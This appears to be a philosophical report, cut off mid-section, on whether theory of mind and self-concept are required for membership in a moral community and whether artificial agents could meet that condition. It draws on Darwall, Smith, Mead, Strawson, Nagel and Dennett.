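# Theory of mind and perspective-taking as a condition of moral community, and whether artificial agents could have them

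## What moral community, theory of mind and perspective-taking mean

A moral community is a set of beings who can make moral claims on one another, understand such claims and respond to them. Theory of mind is the capacity to attribute beliefs, desires, intentions and feelings to others and to oneself. Many philosophers hold that a being needs theory of mind to belong to a moral community, because it can take part in morality only if it can see itself as one self among others and work out how those others think and react. If they are right, this requirement affects whether infants and animals count as members, how we should understand autism and psychopathy, and whether a robot or chatbot could owe anyone an apology.

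A man on a crowded train steps back onto a stranger's foot. She gasps and glares at him. He turns, sees her face, moves his foot and apologizes, saying he hadn't seen her. She nods to accept the apology.

### Claims and those who can answer them

In *Law and the Second-Person Standpoint*, the philosopher Stephen Darwall (2007) uses much the same incident to separate two ways of giving the man a reason to move. In the first, the woman gets him to see that she is in pain and to want the pain to stop. A whimper addressed to nobody could do this, and anyone in a position to help would have the same reason. In the second, she demands that he move. He can accept that reason only if he accepts her authority to make the demand, and if he stays where he is, she has grounds for complaint. Darwall calls this a second-personal reason, one whose validity depends on relations of authority and accountability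 between persons. He holds that moral obligations are what members of the moral community have the authority to demand of each other.

Darwall also imagines a man who carefully avoids stepping on other people's feet and gives that rule the greatest possible weight, but denies that anyone has standing to demand that he follow it. His conduct may be faultless, but on Darwall's account he cannot consistently think he is morally obligated to follow the rule, because he thinks he answers to no one. Good conduct alone therefore doesn't show that a person or machine takes part in making and answering claims.

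The woman made her claim with a glare that expressed resentment. The philosopher P. F. Strawson used the term "reactive attitudes" for resentment, gratitude, indignation, guilt and similar responses to the good or ill will people show. *Naturalizing Darwall's Second Person Standpoint* (Isern-Mas and Gomila, 2020) turns Darwall's conceptual analysis into an account of human psychology, and treats such reactions as implicit demands and reproaches as explicit ones. Both are moral address, meaning blame, demand or praise directed at a person whom the speaker expects to understand and answer it. The man answered with an apology, which on Darwall's view he would have owed even if she had made no demand, since he could hold himself to account.

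"Moral community" also has a wider sense. Seven Pillars Institute's *Moral Community* includes every entity regarded as a moral agent or as having moral worth, and gives fetuses and animals as disputed cases. If the man had trodden on a baby's hand, he would have injured a member of this wide community, but the baby could not have reproached him, accepted his apology or apologised in turn. The narrow community includes only those who can answer for their conduct. In this report, "moral community" means the narrow one unless qualified.

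Three further terms classify individuals. A moral agent is a being that others can hold responsible for what it does. Not every agent is a moral agent. *Letting Animals Off the Hook* (Delon, 2024) gives the examples of children in a playground and dogs at play, who act and may even follow tacit rules, though onlookers hesitate to hold them morally responsible. A moral patient is a being to whom others owe something for its own sake, whether or not it can owe anything back. The woman on the train is both a moral agent and a moral patient, while the baby is only a patient. A moral subject, in the philosopher Mark Rowlands's term, is a being that is sometimes moved by moral considerations but is not responsible for its acts. *Animal Morality* (Monsó, Benz-Schwarzburg and Bremhorst, 2018) lists the motives Rowlands has in mind, including compassion and patience but also malice and spite.

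Some theories link being a moral patient more closely to being a moral agent. Monsó and colleagues trace the idea that justice is owed to those who can themselves take part in just arrangements through the contract tradition, from Epicurus to John Rawls. This idea needs its own defence, because a baby's inability to respond to a claim doesn't show that treading on its hand does it no wrong. The distinction between agents and patients also applies to machines. *From Warranty Voids to Uprising Advocacy*, a study of how people perceive social robots, treats a robot's capacity to do good and its standing as a possible victim as two dimensions of moral status.

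### What the man on the train has to work out

The term "theory of mind" comes from work on chimpanzees. Premack and Woodruff (1978) wrote that an individual has a theory of mind if it "imputes mental states to himself and to others". They called this a theory because nobody can observe the states directly and because attributing them makes it possible to predict behaviour. Most uses of this ability are mundane. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of watching a woman rummage in her purse and thinking that she wants something, perhaps her phone, and believes it is in there.

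According to Isern-Mas and Gomila, making sense of a claim requires attributing intentions to the other party, working out what they know, and reading emotions from their expression. The man has to do all three to see that the woman is hurt and angry, that she wants him to move, and that she may believe he trod on her deliberately. She has made an attribution too, since resenting what he did involves taking it as intentional. He corrects that attribution when he says "I hadn't seen you."

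He might have managed part of this by behaviour reading, which is predicting what others will do from patterns in their behaviour, without attributing mental states to them. If he had learnt only that a gasp behind him tends to come before a shout, and that moving his foot prevents the shout, he would step aside just as promptly. It is hard to tell from outside whether someone is reading behaviour or attributing mental states, a difficulty that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Social Cognition* (2024) calls "the logical problem". An animal that seems to know what a rival sees must have some observable cue to it, such as the direction of the rival's gaze, so a sceptic can always propose that the animal tracks only the cue.

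Perspective-taking is working out how a situation looks, or feels, from another's position. It comes in three kinds:

- Visual perspective-taking concerns what another person can see and how it looks from there. The man may realise that the woman, facing his back, could not see that a bag blocked his view.
- Cognitive perspective-taking concerns what the other person thinks, here that he was careless or hostile.
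- Affective perspective-taking concerns what the other person feels.

In each case he can ask how he would see or feel things in her place, or how she does in her own. He is wearing boots and she is wearing sandals, so if he asks only how much he would mind, he will misjudge how much she minds. Premack and Woodruff considered a version of the first method, which they called "empathy", as a rival explanation of their results, and proposed a test for it. If a subject's predictions stay the same whoever the other individual is, the subject is basing them on itself.

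"Empathy" more often refers to feelings, and it has two kinds. Cognitive empathy is knowing what another person feels, and affective empathy is being moved by it. A man who works out that a woman is in pain has cognitive empathy, and if he winces, he has affective empathy too. A bully who treads on people's feet for fun relies on cognitive empathy to know that it hurts them.

Attributions of mental states can also be nested, and the order of intentionality is the number of states stacked inside each other. For example, "he believes that she wants him to move" is second-order. An apology involves a third-order state when he wants her to believe that he did not intend the harm, and a fourth-order state when she recognises that he wants her to believe this. Premack and Woodruff thought that about four steps of embedding are enough to make human beings uncomfortable, so an everyday apology is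 already close to that limit. The philosopher Daniel Dennett included such nesting in his account of what a person is.

The man also has to represent himself. A self-model is a system's representation of itself, including what it does and does not know, and the man uses his when he says "I hadn't seen you." Literal theory of mind is stating correctly what another thinks, while functional theory of mind is acting well on it. If the man correctly remarked that the woman seemed to want him to move, but didn't move, he would have only the literal kind.

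### The false-belief task

The standard test grew out of a dispute over what Premack and Woodruff had found. They showed Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee, thirty-second videotapes of a human actor in a cage struggling to reach bananas that hung too high, lay outside the bars or sat behind a box. They paused each tape and left her alone with two photographs, one of which showed a solution, such as the actor stepping onto a box. She chose correctly on 21 of 24 trials. All three mistakes came from one problem, in which heavy cement blocks weighed the box down. Premack and Woodruff proposed that she attributed to the actor a desire for the bananas and knowledge of how to reach them. They admitted that she might instead have been completing a familiar sequence of events or picking what she would have done herself, and that this experiment could not rule out either explanation.

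Three philosophers, Dennett, Jonathan Bennett and Gilbert Harman, independently saw how to improve the test. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they objected that a subject who shares the actor's state of mind can correctly predict what the actor will do by reasoning from its own. A convincing test needs their states of mind to differ, and belief suits this purpose because a belief can be false. Dennett suggested letting a chimpanzee watch an experimenter leave a key in one box, then watch somebody else move the key to another box while the experimenter was away. The test would be whether the chimpanzee expected the experimenter to look in the first box.

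The psychologists Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner turned this idea into an experiment with children in 1983. A character puts an object in one place and leaves, and someone moves it in his absence. The child then has to show where the character will look for it when he returns. In the figures that PsychTable's *Theory of Mind* reproduces, none of the three- to four-year-olds pointed to the original place in both stories they heard. Among four- to six-year-olds 57% did, and among six- to nine-year-olds 86%. Children who predicted the search correctly also worked out, 85% of the time, where the character would send other people. He would direct a friend to the original place, where he still believed the object was, and a rival he meant to deceive to the other place, where it actually was.

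The familiar form is the Sally-Anne task, which Baron-Cohen (1985) and two co-authors used with autistic children. It runs as follows:

1. Sally puts a marble in her basket and goes out.
2. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box.
3. Sally comes back and wants her marble. Where will she look?

A child who answers "in the basket" has predicted an action from a belief the child knows is false, while one who answers "in the box" has predicted it from where the marble really is.

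A child who gives the wrong answer may still understand that beliefs can be false. Bloom and German (2000) point out that the child must also follow two characters through a story, realise that Sally could not have seen the switch, and remember both the old location and the new one. Difficulty with any of these could produce a wrong answer. Forgetting cannot explain every wrong answer, though. When Wimmer and Perner's four- to six-year-olds answered wrongly, they had forgotten the original location in only about a fifth of cases.

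The task also tests only one part of theory of mind. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, preschoolers in North America and Europe usually learn first that people can want different things, then that they can hold different beliefs, then that someone can be ignorant of a fact, then that someone can believe a falsehood, and last that a person can hide a feeling. In China, Japan and Singapore, the second and third steps are reversed. A child near the start of this sequence may understand that her brother wants his toy back, but not yet that a stranger who politely says "it's fine" is hiding anger.

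### The argument in five steps

With these terms, the case for making theory of mind a condition of moral community runs:

1. Taking part in a moral community means making, understanding and answering claims.
2. Answering a claim requires grasping how things stand for the claimant and how the claimant will react.
3. It also requires seeing oneself as one party among others.
4. So only a being with theory of mind and a concept of itself can take part.
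5. So an artificial agent can take part only if it can have both.

Step (1) is Darwall's picture of morality, and a critic who bases morality on something else, such as compassion, can reject the argument there. Step (2) draws on the kind of psychology that Isern-Mas and Gomila describe. It combines two separable demands, foreseeing how the claimant will react and grasping how things stand for her. Behaviour reading might be enough for the first. The inference to (4) therefore depends on the second, because only that one requires understanding her mind.

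The support for (3) is that the parties can change places. If somebody treads on the man's foot tomorrow, he will expect from that person what the woman expected from him. Darwall calls the ability involved second-personal competence, which includes holding oneself to the demands one would make of anyone. A being that had no idea its own demands could apply to itself would be unable to apologise, though it could complain.

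The conclusion gives only a necessary condition. Isern-Mas and Gomila allow that chimpanzees might have every psychological capacity on the list and still not be competent to make and answer claims. And (4) does not specify how much theory of mind is enough. A child can recognise a claim such as wanting a toy back before she can pass the Sally-Anne task.

### Three strengths of "required"

Much depends on what "requires" means in (2) and (3). The debate over whether morality requires empathy has already distinguished some of the possible meanings. Prinz's *Against Empathy* considers in turn several ways empathy might be a precondition of morality. Passos-Ferreira's reply, *In defense of empathy*, lists constitutive, epistemic, developmental, motivational and normative versions. For theory of mind, three strengths of requirement matter most.

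The strongest reading makes theory of mind part of what morality is. Prinz illustrates this kind of claim for empathy with an interpretation of Hume on which moral approval consists partly of sharing the pleasure of the people who benefit. The equivalent claim for theory of mind is that someone who says sorry with no idea that anyone has been hurt or offended hasn't apologized. On this reading, (4) holds for every possible being, and (5) follows directly.

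A weaker claim is that theory of mind is needed to acquire morality. *From ape empathy to human morality?* reassesses a similar claim about empathy, that moral decision making cannot develop without it. What is needed to learn an ability may not be needed afterwards, as a child may need fingers to learn to add but an adult does not. It may also never be needed by something that gains the ability in another way, as a pocket calculator can add without fingers. On this reading, (4) describes how human beings enter the moral community, and (5) needs a further argument that an artificial agent would have to enter it the same way.

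The way children enter the moral community complicates this. *On the very idea of criteria for personhood* (Chappell, 2011) quotes Darwall's observation that adults sometimes treat children as though they were already fit to be held accountable, knowing that this is an illusion, as a way of making them so. Chappell goes further and denies that capacities such as rationality and self-awareness are tests someone must pass to count as a person. A mother who asks her three-day-old baby whether it would like more milk hasn't first checked that it can reason, and talking to it for years as if it can reason helps it become able to. This is a good objection to using (4) as a test that newcomers must pass before anyone speaks to them. It is a weaker objection to (4) as a statement about who can answer, since the baby still can't. Chappell adds that people usually recognise someone as a person along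 biological lines, so they might not treat a machine as a person before it had these capacities.

On the weakest reading, theory of mind usually helps but is not required. Someone who is poor at reading faces can ask "did that hurt?" and "what would you like me to do?" and act on the replies. If asking could always replace working out what another person thinks or feels, (4) would be false as it stands, and an artificial agent that could not tell what the woman on the train was thinking might still be able to answer her. A defender of (4) will reply that understanding her answer already requires some grasp of what it is to be hurt or to want something.

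## Whether one becomes a self by taking the view of others

Step (3) of the argument was that answering a claim requires seeing oneself as one party among others. The man on the train has to recognise that he is the one standing on her foot, and that she may demand of him what he would demand of a stranger who stood on his. Some philosophers hold that people learn to see themselves this way only through other people. Others make no claim about learning, but argue that without such a view nobody could think about their own mind or have a moral reason to do anything. The difference matters for any being, such as an artificial agent, that never had a human childhood.

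### Smith's mirror

In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), Adam Smith imagines a human being who grows up entirely alone. In the passage, reprinted in AdamSmithWorks' *TMS Reading Guide*, the solitary man has joys and sorrows, but his attention goes to what causes them. He can no more think about whether his feelings and conduct are fitting than about whether his face is handsome, because he has no mirror for either. Society provides the mirror, since other people's faces and behaviour show him when they approve of his feelings and when they are disgusted by them. He then begins to have feelings about his own feelings.

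Smith thinks people judge others first. They then discover that others judge them just as freely, worry about those judgments, and start to examine their own conduct as others would see it. A person who does this divides himself into a judge and the person judged. Smith calls an ideally fair judge of this kind the impartial spectator.

Smith wavers over how much the solitary man lacks. He writes first that the man could not think about his own character at all, and then that his feelings could never interest him enough to hold his attention. The weaker version is easier to believe, but it allows that he could become interested in other ways. For example, a hermit who keeps breaking his traps in anger might start to think about his temper.

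Smith denies that the mirror reduces conscience to a concern for popularity, on the ground that people want "not only to be loved, but to be lovely", which means deserving the love. If the woman on the train glares at the wrong passenger, the man escapes her blame, but he still finds himself at fault if he looks at what he did as a well-informed onlooker would. Similarly, anyone who praises a man for something he did not do is really praising somebody else. People may learn from others how to look at themselves from outside, but they can still judge themselves differently than those others do.

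### Mead: from gestures to the community

George Herbert Mead, an American pragmatist philosopher, based his theory of how selves develop on a similar idea. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *George Herbert Mead (1863—1931)*, his students put together four books after his death, partly from stenographic records of his lectures in Chicago. In one of them, *Mind Self and Society*, Mead defines a self as something that can be an object to itself. A body can act intelligently without a self. Someone running from a pursuer may be too absorbed in running to be aware of himself at all, and feeling one's own hand is in itself no different from feeling a table. Mead argues that a person becomes an object to himself by taking up the attitudes that other people have towards him.

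The process starts with what Mead calls a conversation of gestures. In a dog-fight, one dog's lunge makes the other shift its stance, and that shift makes the first dog change its attack. Boxers and fencers adjust to each other in much the same way, mostly without thinking. But neither dog responds to its own lunge as the other dog does.

Mead calls a gesture a significant symbol when it arouses the same response in the person making it as in the person receiving it. Speech is the main example, because speakers hear themselves. A man who starts to say something unpleasant may realise that it is cruel and stop, because he responds to his own words as his listener would. Mead thinks this account avoids a problem in the work of the psychologist Wilhelm Wundt, who explained communication by assuming minds that already had ideas to exchange, and so could not explain where the minds came from.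 Mead holds that minds develop out of communication.

Mead admits that the mechanism works less well for emotions, since a man who uses a threatening voice does not frighten himself. If so, the man on the train could understand "move your foot", because he can imagine saying it, without feeling any of the woman's pain. Mead accepts this consequence and regards the self as essentially cognitive rather than emotional.

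Children practise taking other people's attitudes in play and later in games. In play, a child is a mother, then a teacher, then a policeman. He sells himself something and buys it, or arrests himself. He switches between these unconnected roles on a whim. A game such as baseball is more demanding, because a child about to throw the ball has to know what the catcher and the other players will do. He has to keep several roles in mind at once and understand how the rules relate them. In Mead's account of rules, a player who takes a certain position can demand certain responses from the others, and he has those responses in himself as well.

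Mead calls the organised team or community, as each member thinks of it, the "generalized other". He illustrates it with property. A dog will fight any other dog that tries to take its bone. A man who says "This is my property" is, Mead argues, appealing to an attitude towards property that everyone in the group has, including himself. He can't consistently make the claim and deny that others may make it against him. This part of Mead's theory is closest to step (3). The woman on the train wants her foot free, as the dog wants its bone, but she also relies on a rule that she would expect the man to hold her to.

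Mead calls the attitudes that a person takes over from the community the "me". These attitudes make the person a member, and Mead writes that "one has to be a member of a community to be a self". The "I" is the individual's response to those attitudes, and it can surprise even the person responding. Because of the "I", members can argue with their community as well as conform to it. Mead thinks that someone who defies everyone around him must appeal to a higher community, one that includes the voices of the past and the future. This raises Smith's problem about the difference between being praised and deserving praise, since a larger crowd can also be wrong. Mead describes the higher community as speaking with the voice of reason, but then its authority seems to come from the reasons rather than the number of people who hold them.

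Mead's claim about the origin of the self is stronger than Smith's. He grants that a person who already has a self could keep it through a lifetime of solitary confinement, but he finds it impossible to conceive of a self arising outside social experience. His main support is that he knows of no behaviour other than language in which individuals become objects to themselves. This is weak support for a claim of impossibility, and his examples are familiar scenes, not experiments. His conclusion also depends partly on how he defines "self". He concedes that if the word meant only a certain feeling of consciousness, there could be a single self in the universe.

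### Strawson: ascribing states of mind to oneself

P. F. Strawson reached a related conclusion without describing how anyone grows up. In *Individuals* (1959), he argues that nobody can ascribe conscious states to himself without being able to ascribe them to other people too. Latta, in *Strawson's Argument against the Cartesian Thesis*, reconstructs the reasoning, which depends on how predicates work:

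1. A predicate such as "is angry" is an expression that can in principle apply meaningfully to any number of individuals.
2. Suppose someone has no idea under what conditions "is in pain" would be correct of anybody else.
3. Then, for him, it can apply meaningfully to only one individual, so he does not have it as a predicate.
4. Without the predicate, he cannot ascribe pain to anyone, and that includes himself.

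Strawson argues that the thought "I am in pain" already uses a concept that covers other people. If he is right, nobody first learns what pain is from their own case and only later wonders whether others have it too, even though people can know they are in pain without studying their own grimaces.

Strawson's argument does not require any other people to exist. Strawson raised the objection that a predicate might in fact be true of only one individual. In Latta's illustration, the only conscious being in a universe might often say "I feel lonely" and never have occasion to say it of anything else. Strawson did not dispute the objection and required only that such a being be prepared to ascribe experiences to others. Latta takes this to mean knowing when it would be correct to do so. In *Selves and Others*, Dow defends the stronger view that awareness of oneself and awareness of others depend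 on each other. This view rules out self-awareness in a being that has never been aware of anyone like itself, a possibility that the traditional idea accepts and Strawson's requirement allows.

The step from (2) to (3) is doubtful. Someone can know that a word could apply to others without knowing how to tell when it does. Smith's solitary man might think of pain as something any creature could have, without knowing how another creature would show it. In *‘Persons’ and Persons*, Snowdon doubts some of Strawson's main arguments, though he thinks Strawson accurately describes how people think of themselves.

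Even a sound version of this argument would leave out much of what morality requires. Strawson uses "person" in a technical sense, for anything that has both experiences and physical characteristics, and Latta points out that a neighbour's canary would qualify. A bully who treads on people's feet for fun can ascribe pain to himself and to his victims, so he satisfies Strawson's condition while ignoring every claim they make on him.

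### Nagel: one person among others equally real

In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), the philosopher Thomas Nagel argues that moral reasons rest on recognising oneself as merely one individual among others who are equally real.

Nagel calls a reason subjective if its general form has to refer back to the person who has it, and objective if it does not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* uses the example of phoning a friend. If the reason for calling is that it would make someone happy, the caller would have just as much reason to phone a stranger who would enjoy it equally, so the reason is objective. If the reason is that it would make the caller's own friend happy, it is subjective. Philosophers now usually call objective reasons agent-neutral and subjective reasons agent-relative.

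Suppose somebody treads on a man's foot. The man thinks that person has a reason to move. He can also describe the scene without saying which person he is, as one person standing on another's foot. Nagel argues that the man must be able to make the same practical judgement about the scene under this description. If he could not, he would be treating his own pain as real in a way that nobody else's is, which Nagel regards as a form of solipsism, the view that one's own mind is the only real one. But if the judgement holds no matter whose foot it is, then the man has the same reason to move when he is standing on someone else's foot.

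Thomas (2026) reports in *The Solipsism of Self-Interest* that the philosopher Nicholas Sturgeon refuted Nagel's argument in 1974 and that Nagel gave it up. Adrian Piper's *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* describes a simple way to escape the charge of solipsism. A man might think of everyone else as "someone" and of himself only as "me", and still sympathize strongly with others and have a vivid sense that they are real. He would lack Nagel's impersonal reasons, but he would hardly be a solipsist. Many philosophers have thought concern for others works this way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hume, Smith and Schopenhauer give sympathy or affection a central role in moral life, whereas Kant and the utilitarians give that role to impartial reason.

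Thomas tries to revive Nagel's conclusion with a thought experiment. An impersonal observer knows every fact about everyone's experience, including the fact that person A feels like A and person B feels like B. At first, the observer controls what A and B do and has no reason to favour either. The observer then jumps into A's mind. Thomas argues that the observer learns nothing new, because it already knew that A feels like A. So the thought "this happiness is mine" cannot supply a reason that was absent before.

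An opponent can accept that the jump brings no new information and still reject the conclusion. A parent has a reason to feed her own child because she is the child's parent, not because she knows something other people don't. Being A might likewise give A reasons that an outside observer lacks. Powell, in *Revisiting Nagel on Altruism*, concludes that any argument of this kind must fail.

Step (3) doesn't need Nagel's argument. Nagel tried to show that recognizing oneself as one among others is enough to produce moral reasons. Step (3) requires only that a being without this recognition could not answer claims. The bully has the recognition but doesn't care, and so is not a counterexample. Even if Nagel's argument had succeeded, it would not have established the kind of claim that the woman on the train makes. It would have shown that there is an objective reason to end her pain, which any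 bystander would share. Darwall's point was that she also has the authority to demand that this particular man move.

### Whether people know themselves or others first

Peter Carruthers, a philosopher of psychology, holds that self-knowledge comes from applying theory of mind to oneself. In *The Opacity of Mind* (2011), he argues that people have direct access to sensory material, such as what they see, their mental images and the sentences they hear in their heads, but not to their own beliefs and decisions. They infer those from the sensory material and their own behaviour, so quickly that they seem to observe them directly. If he is right, no human being could satisfy step (3) without theory of mind, because people would use the same ability to think about their own intentions as to think about other people's.

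Carruthers relies heavily on cases in which people sincerely misreport their own minds. In a 1977 paper, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who compared identical pairs of stockings, tended to choose the pair furthest to the right, and said they chose it for its quality. The shoppers were wrong about why they preferred a pair, though perhaps not about which one they preferred. A more telling case is that of a patient whose brain hemispheres had been surgically disconnected. When experimenters flashed the word "walk" to his right hemisphere, he got up, and when they asked why, he said he was going to get a Coke. He seems to have inferred an intention from his own behaviour, but people with ordinary brains may not learn their intentions in the same way.

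Carruthers's view gives Mead less support than it might seem to. Carruthers thinks the ability to read minds is largely a product of evolution, whereas Mead thinks each person builds it through conversation. Someone can also interpret her own behaviour without adopting anyone else's attitude towards it.

Simulation theorists reverse the order. In the version that the philosopher Alvin Goldman defends, the man on the train imagines himself in the woman's position, recognises the reaction this produces in his own mind, and attributes it to her. His knowledge of her mind therefore depends on knowledge of his own. Smith described something similar when he wrote that people judge another man's conduct by bringing his case home to themselves. This is consistent with his mirror argument, because the solitary man has the feelings he would need to imagine somebody else's but no view of whether his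 own are fitting.

If Goldman is right, people do not first learn about their own minds from others. Step (3) still holds, because a simulation goes wrong unless the person running it keeps track of who is who. The man in boots has to imagine wearing her sandals, then remember that the resentment he imagined is hers and is directed at him.

Experiments have not shown that children understand their own beliefs before they understand other people's. In one common test, a child opens a sweet packet, finds pencils inside, and is asked what she thought was in it before she opened it. Many three-year-olds answer "pencils", misreporting their own belief of a minute ago much as they mispredict where Sally will look for her marble. In 2001, Henry Wellman and colleagues combined the results of many such studies and found that children did about equally well on questions about their own false beliefs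 and other people's. Carruthers would expect this result. It counts against Goldman's view but does not refute it, because he can reply that remembering a past belief is harder than noticing a present one.

### Self-awareness before any social kind

Phenomenologists, philosophers who study the structure of experience as people live it, object that all these accounts overlook an earlier form of self-awareness. On their view, a person who is in pain, thirsty or watching a sunset is already aware of the experience as her own, without reflecting on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenological Approaches to Self-Consciousness* calls this prereflective self-consciousness and distinguishes it from recognising oneself in a mirror, saying "I", or telling the story of one's life.

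Mead knew a version of the objection, that a pain is always somebody's pain, and found some truth in it. He replied that having an experience nobody else can reach is different from being an object to oneself. Only the sufferer has access to a toothache, but he can have one without considering himself from anyone's point of view. He can even attend to the pain in a detached way until it hardly seems his.

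Much of this disagreement is about what counts as a "self". If prereflective awareness counts, Mead was wrong that selves arise only in society, because a newborn baby in pain might already have one. But the baby still can't think of itself as the one who hurt somebody. For that, it would need to see its own action as an event that others also see and may object to. Jean-Paul Sartre, himself a phenomenologist, described this change in a man peering through a keyhole. The man's attention is on the scene in the room until he hears footsteps behind him. Then he feels ashamed and becomes aware of himself as someone caught looking.

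### What mirror self-recognition shows

In 1970, the psychologist Gordon Gallup published a test that seemed to measure self-awareness directly. He let chimpanzees get used to a mirror, anaesthetised them, and dabbed red dye on their faces where they could see it only in the mirror. When they woke and saw their reflections, they touched the marks on their own faces. Beulah Amsterdam independently developed a similar test for children. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Gallup's test was particularly influential in making self-consciousness a topic for cognitive science.

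An animal that passes the mirror test has worked out that the body in the mirror is its own, perhaps by noticing that the reflection moves whenever it does. The result doesn't show that the animal knows what it believes or has any idea how it looks to others. In Mead's terms, it has found one more way to see a part of its body. According to Boise State University's *Self-Awareness and Consciousness*, children pass at about two. That is usually two years or more before they pass the Sally-Anne task.

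Failure on the mirror test is just as hard to interpret. Some animals rely more on smell than on sight, and others may notice the mark and not care about it. Boise State University reports that some rhesus macaques passed only after training, and that positive results for ants and the cleaner wrasse, a small reef fish, have led researchers to question the test. Either these animals have a richer sense of themselves than most people supposed, or passing requires less than Gallup thought. Schilhab (2017), in *Mirror self-recognition*, describes continuing disputes over the method and the theory behind it.

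In 1971, Gallup and colleagues reported that chimpanzees reared in isolation did not recognise themselves in mirrors, while chimpanzees reared with others did. This is what one would expect if, as Smith and Mead thought, a self develops through contact with others. But isolation harms young chimpanzees in many other ways, any of which could explain the result.

DeGrazia, in *Animal Self-Awareness*, questions the assumption in much of this work that self-awareness is a single thing that one test could detect. He finds the same assumption in John Locke's account of persons as rational beings who are aware of themselves as persisting over time and can therefore appropriately be held accountable. The mirror test does not measure Locke's kind of self-awareness, which matters for answering claims. A person who answers for an act has to connect himself with whoever did it earlier, whereas an animal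 recognising its reflection has to connect two things happening now.

### What belongs to morality and what belongs to growing up

Mead's account of play and games, and Smith's account of learning to judge oneself by first judging others, describe how human beings come to see themselves from outside. The dispute between Carruthers and Goldman is also about how human minds work. None of this shows that another kind of being would have to acquire its self-concept in the same way. If designers could give an artificial agent a self-model that served the same function, the agent would not first need to play at being other people.

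Strawson's argument, if it works, applies to any being that ascribes mental states to itself, whatever its history. On this argument, grasping other minds is part of thinking about one's own, which connects step (3) to theory of mind but does not connect either of them to morality. Nagel tried to make the self-concept part of morality by deriving moral reasons from it, but the derivation fails.

The best support for step (3) comes from the parts of Smith and Mead that are not about childhood. Someone who demands his property back without seeing that others could make the same demand of him is making a threat, not a claim. Someone who says sorry without seeing that another person may judge his act has not apologised. These points concern what claims and apologies are, so they hold for every possible claimant. Claiming and apologising require only a modest self-concept, without the wants about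 one's own wants that the philosopher Harry Frankfurt thought essential to being a person. But that self-concept must include one's past, because the man on the train can apologise only if he takes himself to be the one who stepped back a moment ago.

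## Dennett's account: a person must be able to treat others as having minds

Smith, Mead and Strawson were interested in how people come to think of themselves as one among others. Daniel Dennett started from accountability and asked what a being must be able to do before others can hold it responsible. Dennett, in *Conditions of Personhood* (1976), separates two notions of a person. In the metaphysical sense, a person is roughly an intelligent, conscious, feeling agent. In the moral sense, a person is an agent who is accountable and who has both rights and responsibilities. He takes up six conditions of personhood that other philosophers had proposed:

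1. Persons are rational.
2. Persons are beings to which we ascribe beliefs, desires and other mental states.
3. Whether something counts as a person depends partly on the attitude, or stance, that others take towards it.
4. A person can reciprocate that stance.
5. A person can communicate in words.
6. A person is conscious in a special way, usually described as self-consciousness.

Dennett accepts all six conditions on some interpretation and argues that they build on one another. The first three come together, reciprocity depends on them, verbal communication depends on reciprocity, self-consciousness on verbal communication, and moral personhood on self-consciousness. Together, these dependencies form an argument that only a being with theory of mind can take part in morality. To answer for its acts, a being must know what it is doing and be able to say why. That requires language, and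 using language requires some grasp of other minds. Anyone who thinks a being could be accountable without theory of mind has to reject one of these dependencies.

### The dog at the door and the bird with the broken wing

The first three conditions define what Dennett calls an intentional system, which is anything whose behaviour people can at least sometimes explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it and assuming that it acts rationally on them. This very large class includes chess computers, since the best way to play against a good one is to assume that it wants to win and knows the position. Even a potted ivy just about qualifies, because someone who supposes that it "wants" light can predict that it will grow around a corner towards a window.

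To reciprocate, a system must take this stance towards something else. It then has beliefs or desires about beliefs and desires, which makes it a second-order intentional system. A dog that begs for supper need not be one, because it may want supper and believe that begging produces it without believing anything about what its master thinks. People likewise put a coin in a vending machine without believing anything about what the machine thinks.

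Peter Ashley sent Dennett a more promising case. Ashley was sitting in the only chair his dog was allowed to sleep in. She whimpered at him without success, then went to the front door and scratched at it. When he got up to let her out, she ran back and climbed into the chair. She seems to have intended Ashley to believe that she wanted to go out, which is a third-order state. Deception is good evidence for the same reason that false beliefs make a good test for children. Ashley's walk to the door can be explained only by what he thought the dog wanted, since she really wanted the chair.

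Dennett then finds a simpler explanation. If the dog regularly scratched at the door to go out, she may just have learnt that scratching brings Ashley there. Only new behaviour, such as running to the window and growling suspiciously, would have ruled this out.

Some low-nesting birds feign a broken wing to lure predators away. They cannot have learnt this by training the local foxes. People usually dismiss the display as instinct, and Dennett agrees that it is rigid and that birds perform it even when they have better reasons to stay on the nest. But any explanation of why the behaviour evolved has to mention that it gives predators a false belief. Dennett concludes that the bird is as much a second-order intentional system as any human, even if it has never had the thought "the fox will think I'm hurt". He had once assumed that second-order states required language, but this example changed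 his mind.

This makes reciprocity easy to achieve. The man on the train has to understand this particular woman's situation, whereas the bird performs the same display for every predator. If the bird satisfies the fourth condition, that condition requires less than the theory of mind in the argument's second step, and the rest has to come from the later conditions.

### Why communication needs a third-order intention

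For the fifth condition, Dennett relies on the philosopher Paul Grice's theory of meaning. *Meaning* (Grice, 1957) distinguishes the way spots mean measles from the way three rings on a bus bell mean that the bus is full. If the spots really mean measles, the patient has measles, but three rings can mean that the bus is full even when it isn't, since the conductor may have miscounted. The rings mean something because somebody means something by them, which Grice explains through that person's intentions.

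One of his examples is a policeman who stops a car by waving. The policeman has three intentions:

1. He intends the driver to stop.
2. He intends her to recognise that he intends her to stop.
3. He intends her to stop at least partly because she recognises this.

The second intention is third-order, since he *intends* that she *recognise* that he *intends* her to stop. A wave stops a car only if the driver understands what the person waving wants. A policeman who stops the car by standing in front of it may also want the driver to know his intention, but she would brake to avoid hitting him even if she did not know it.

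Two more of Grice's cases show why the simpler intentions are not enough. A man who leaves someone else's handkerchief near a murder scene intends the detective to form a belief, but he hasn't told the detective anything, because he hides his intention. When Herod presents Salome with the head of John the Baptist, he openly intends her to believe that John is dead. He still hasn't told her so, because the head would convince her whatever she thought of his intentions.

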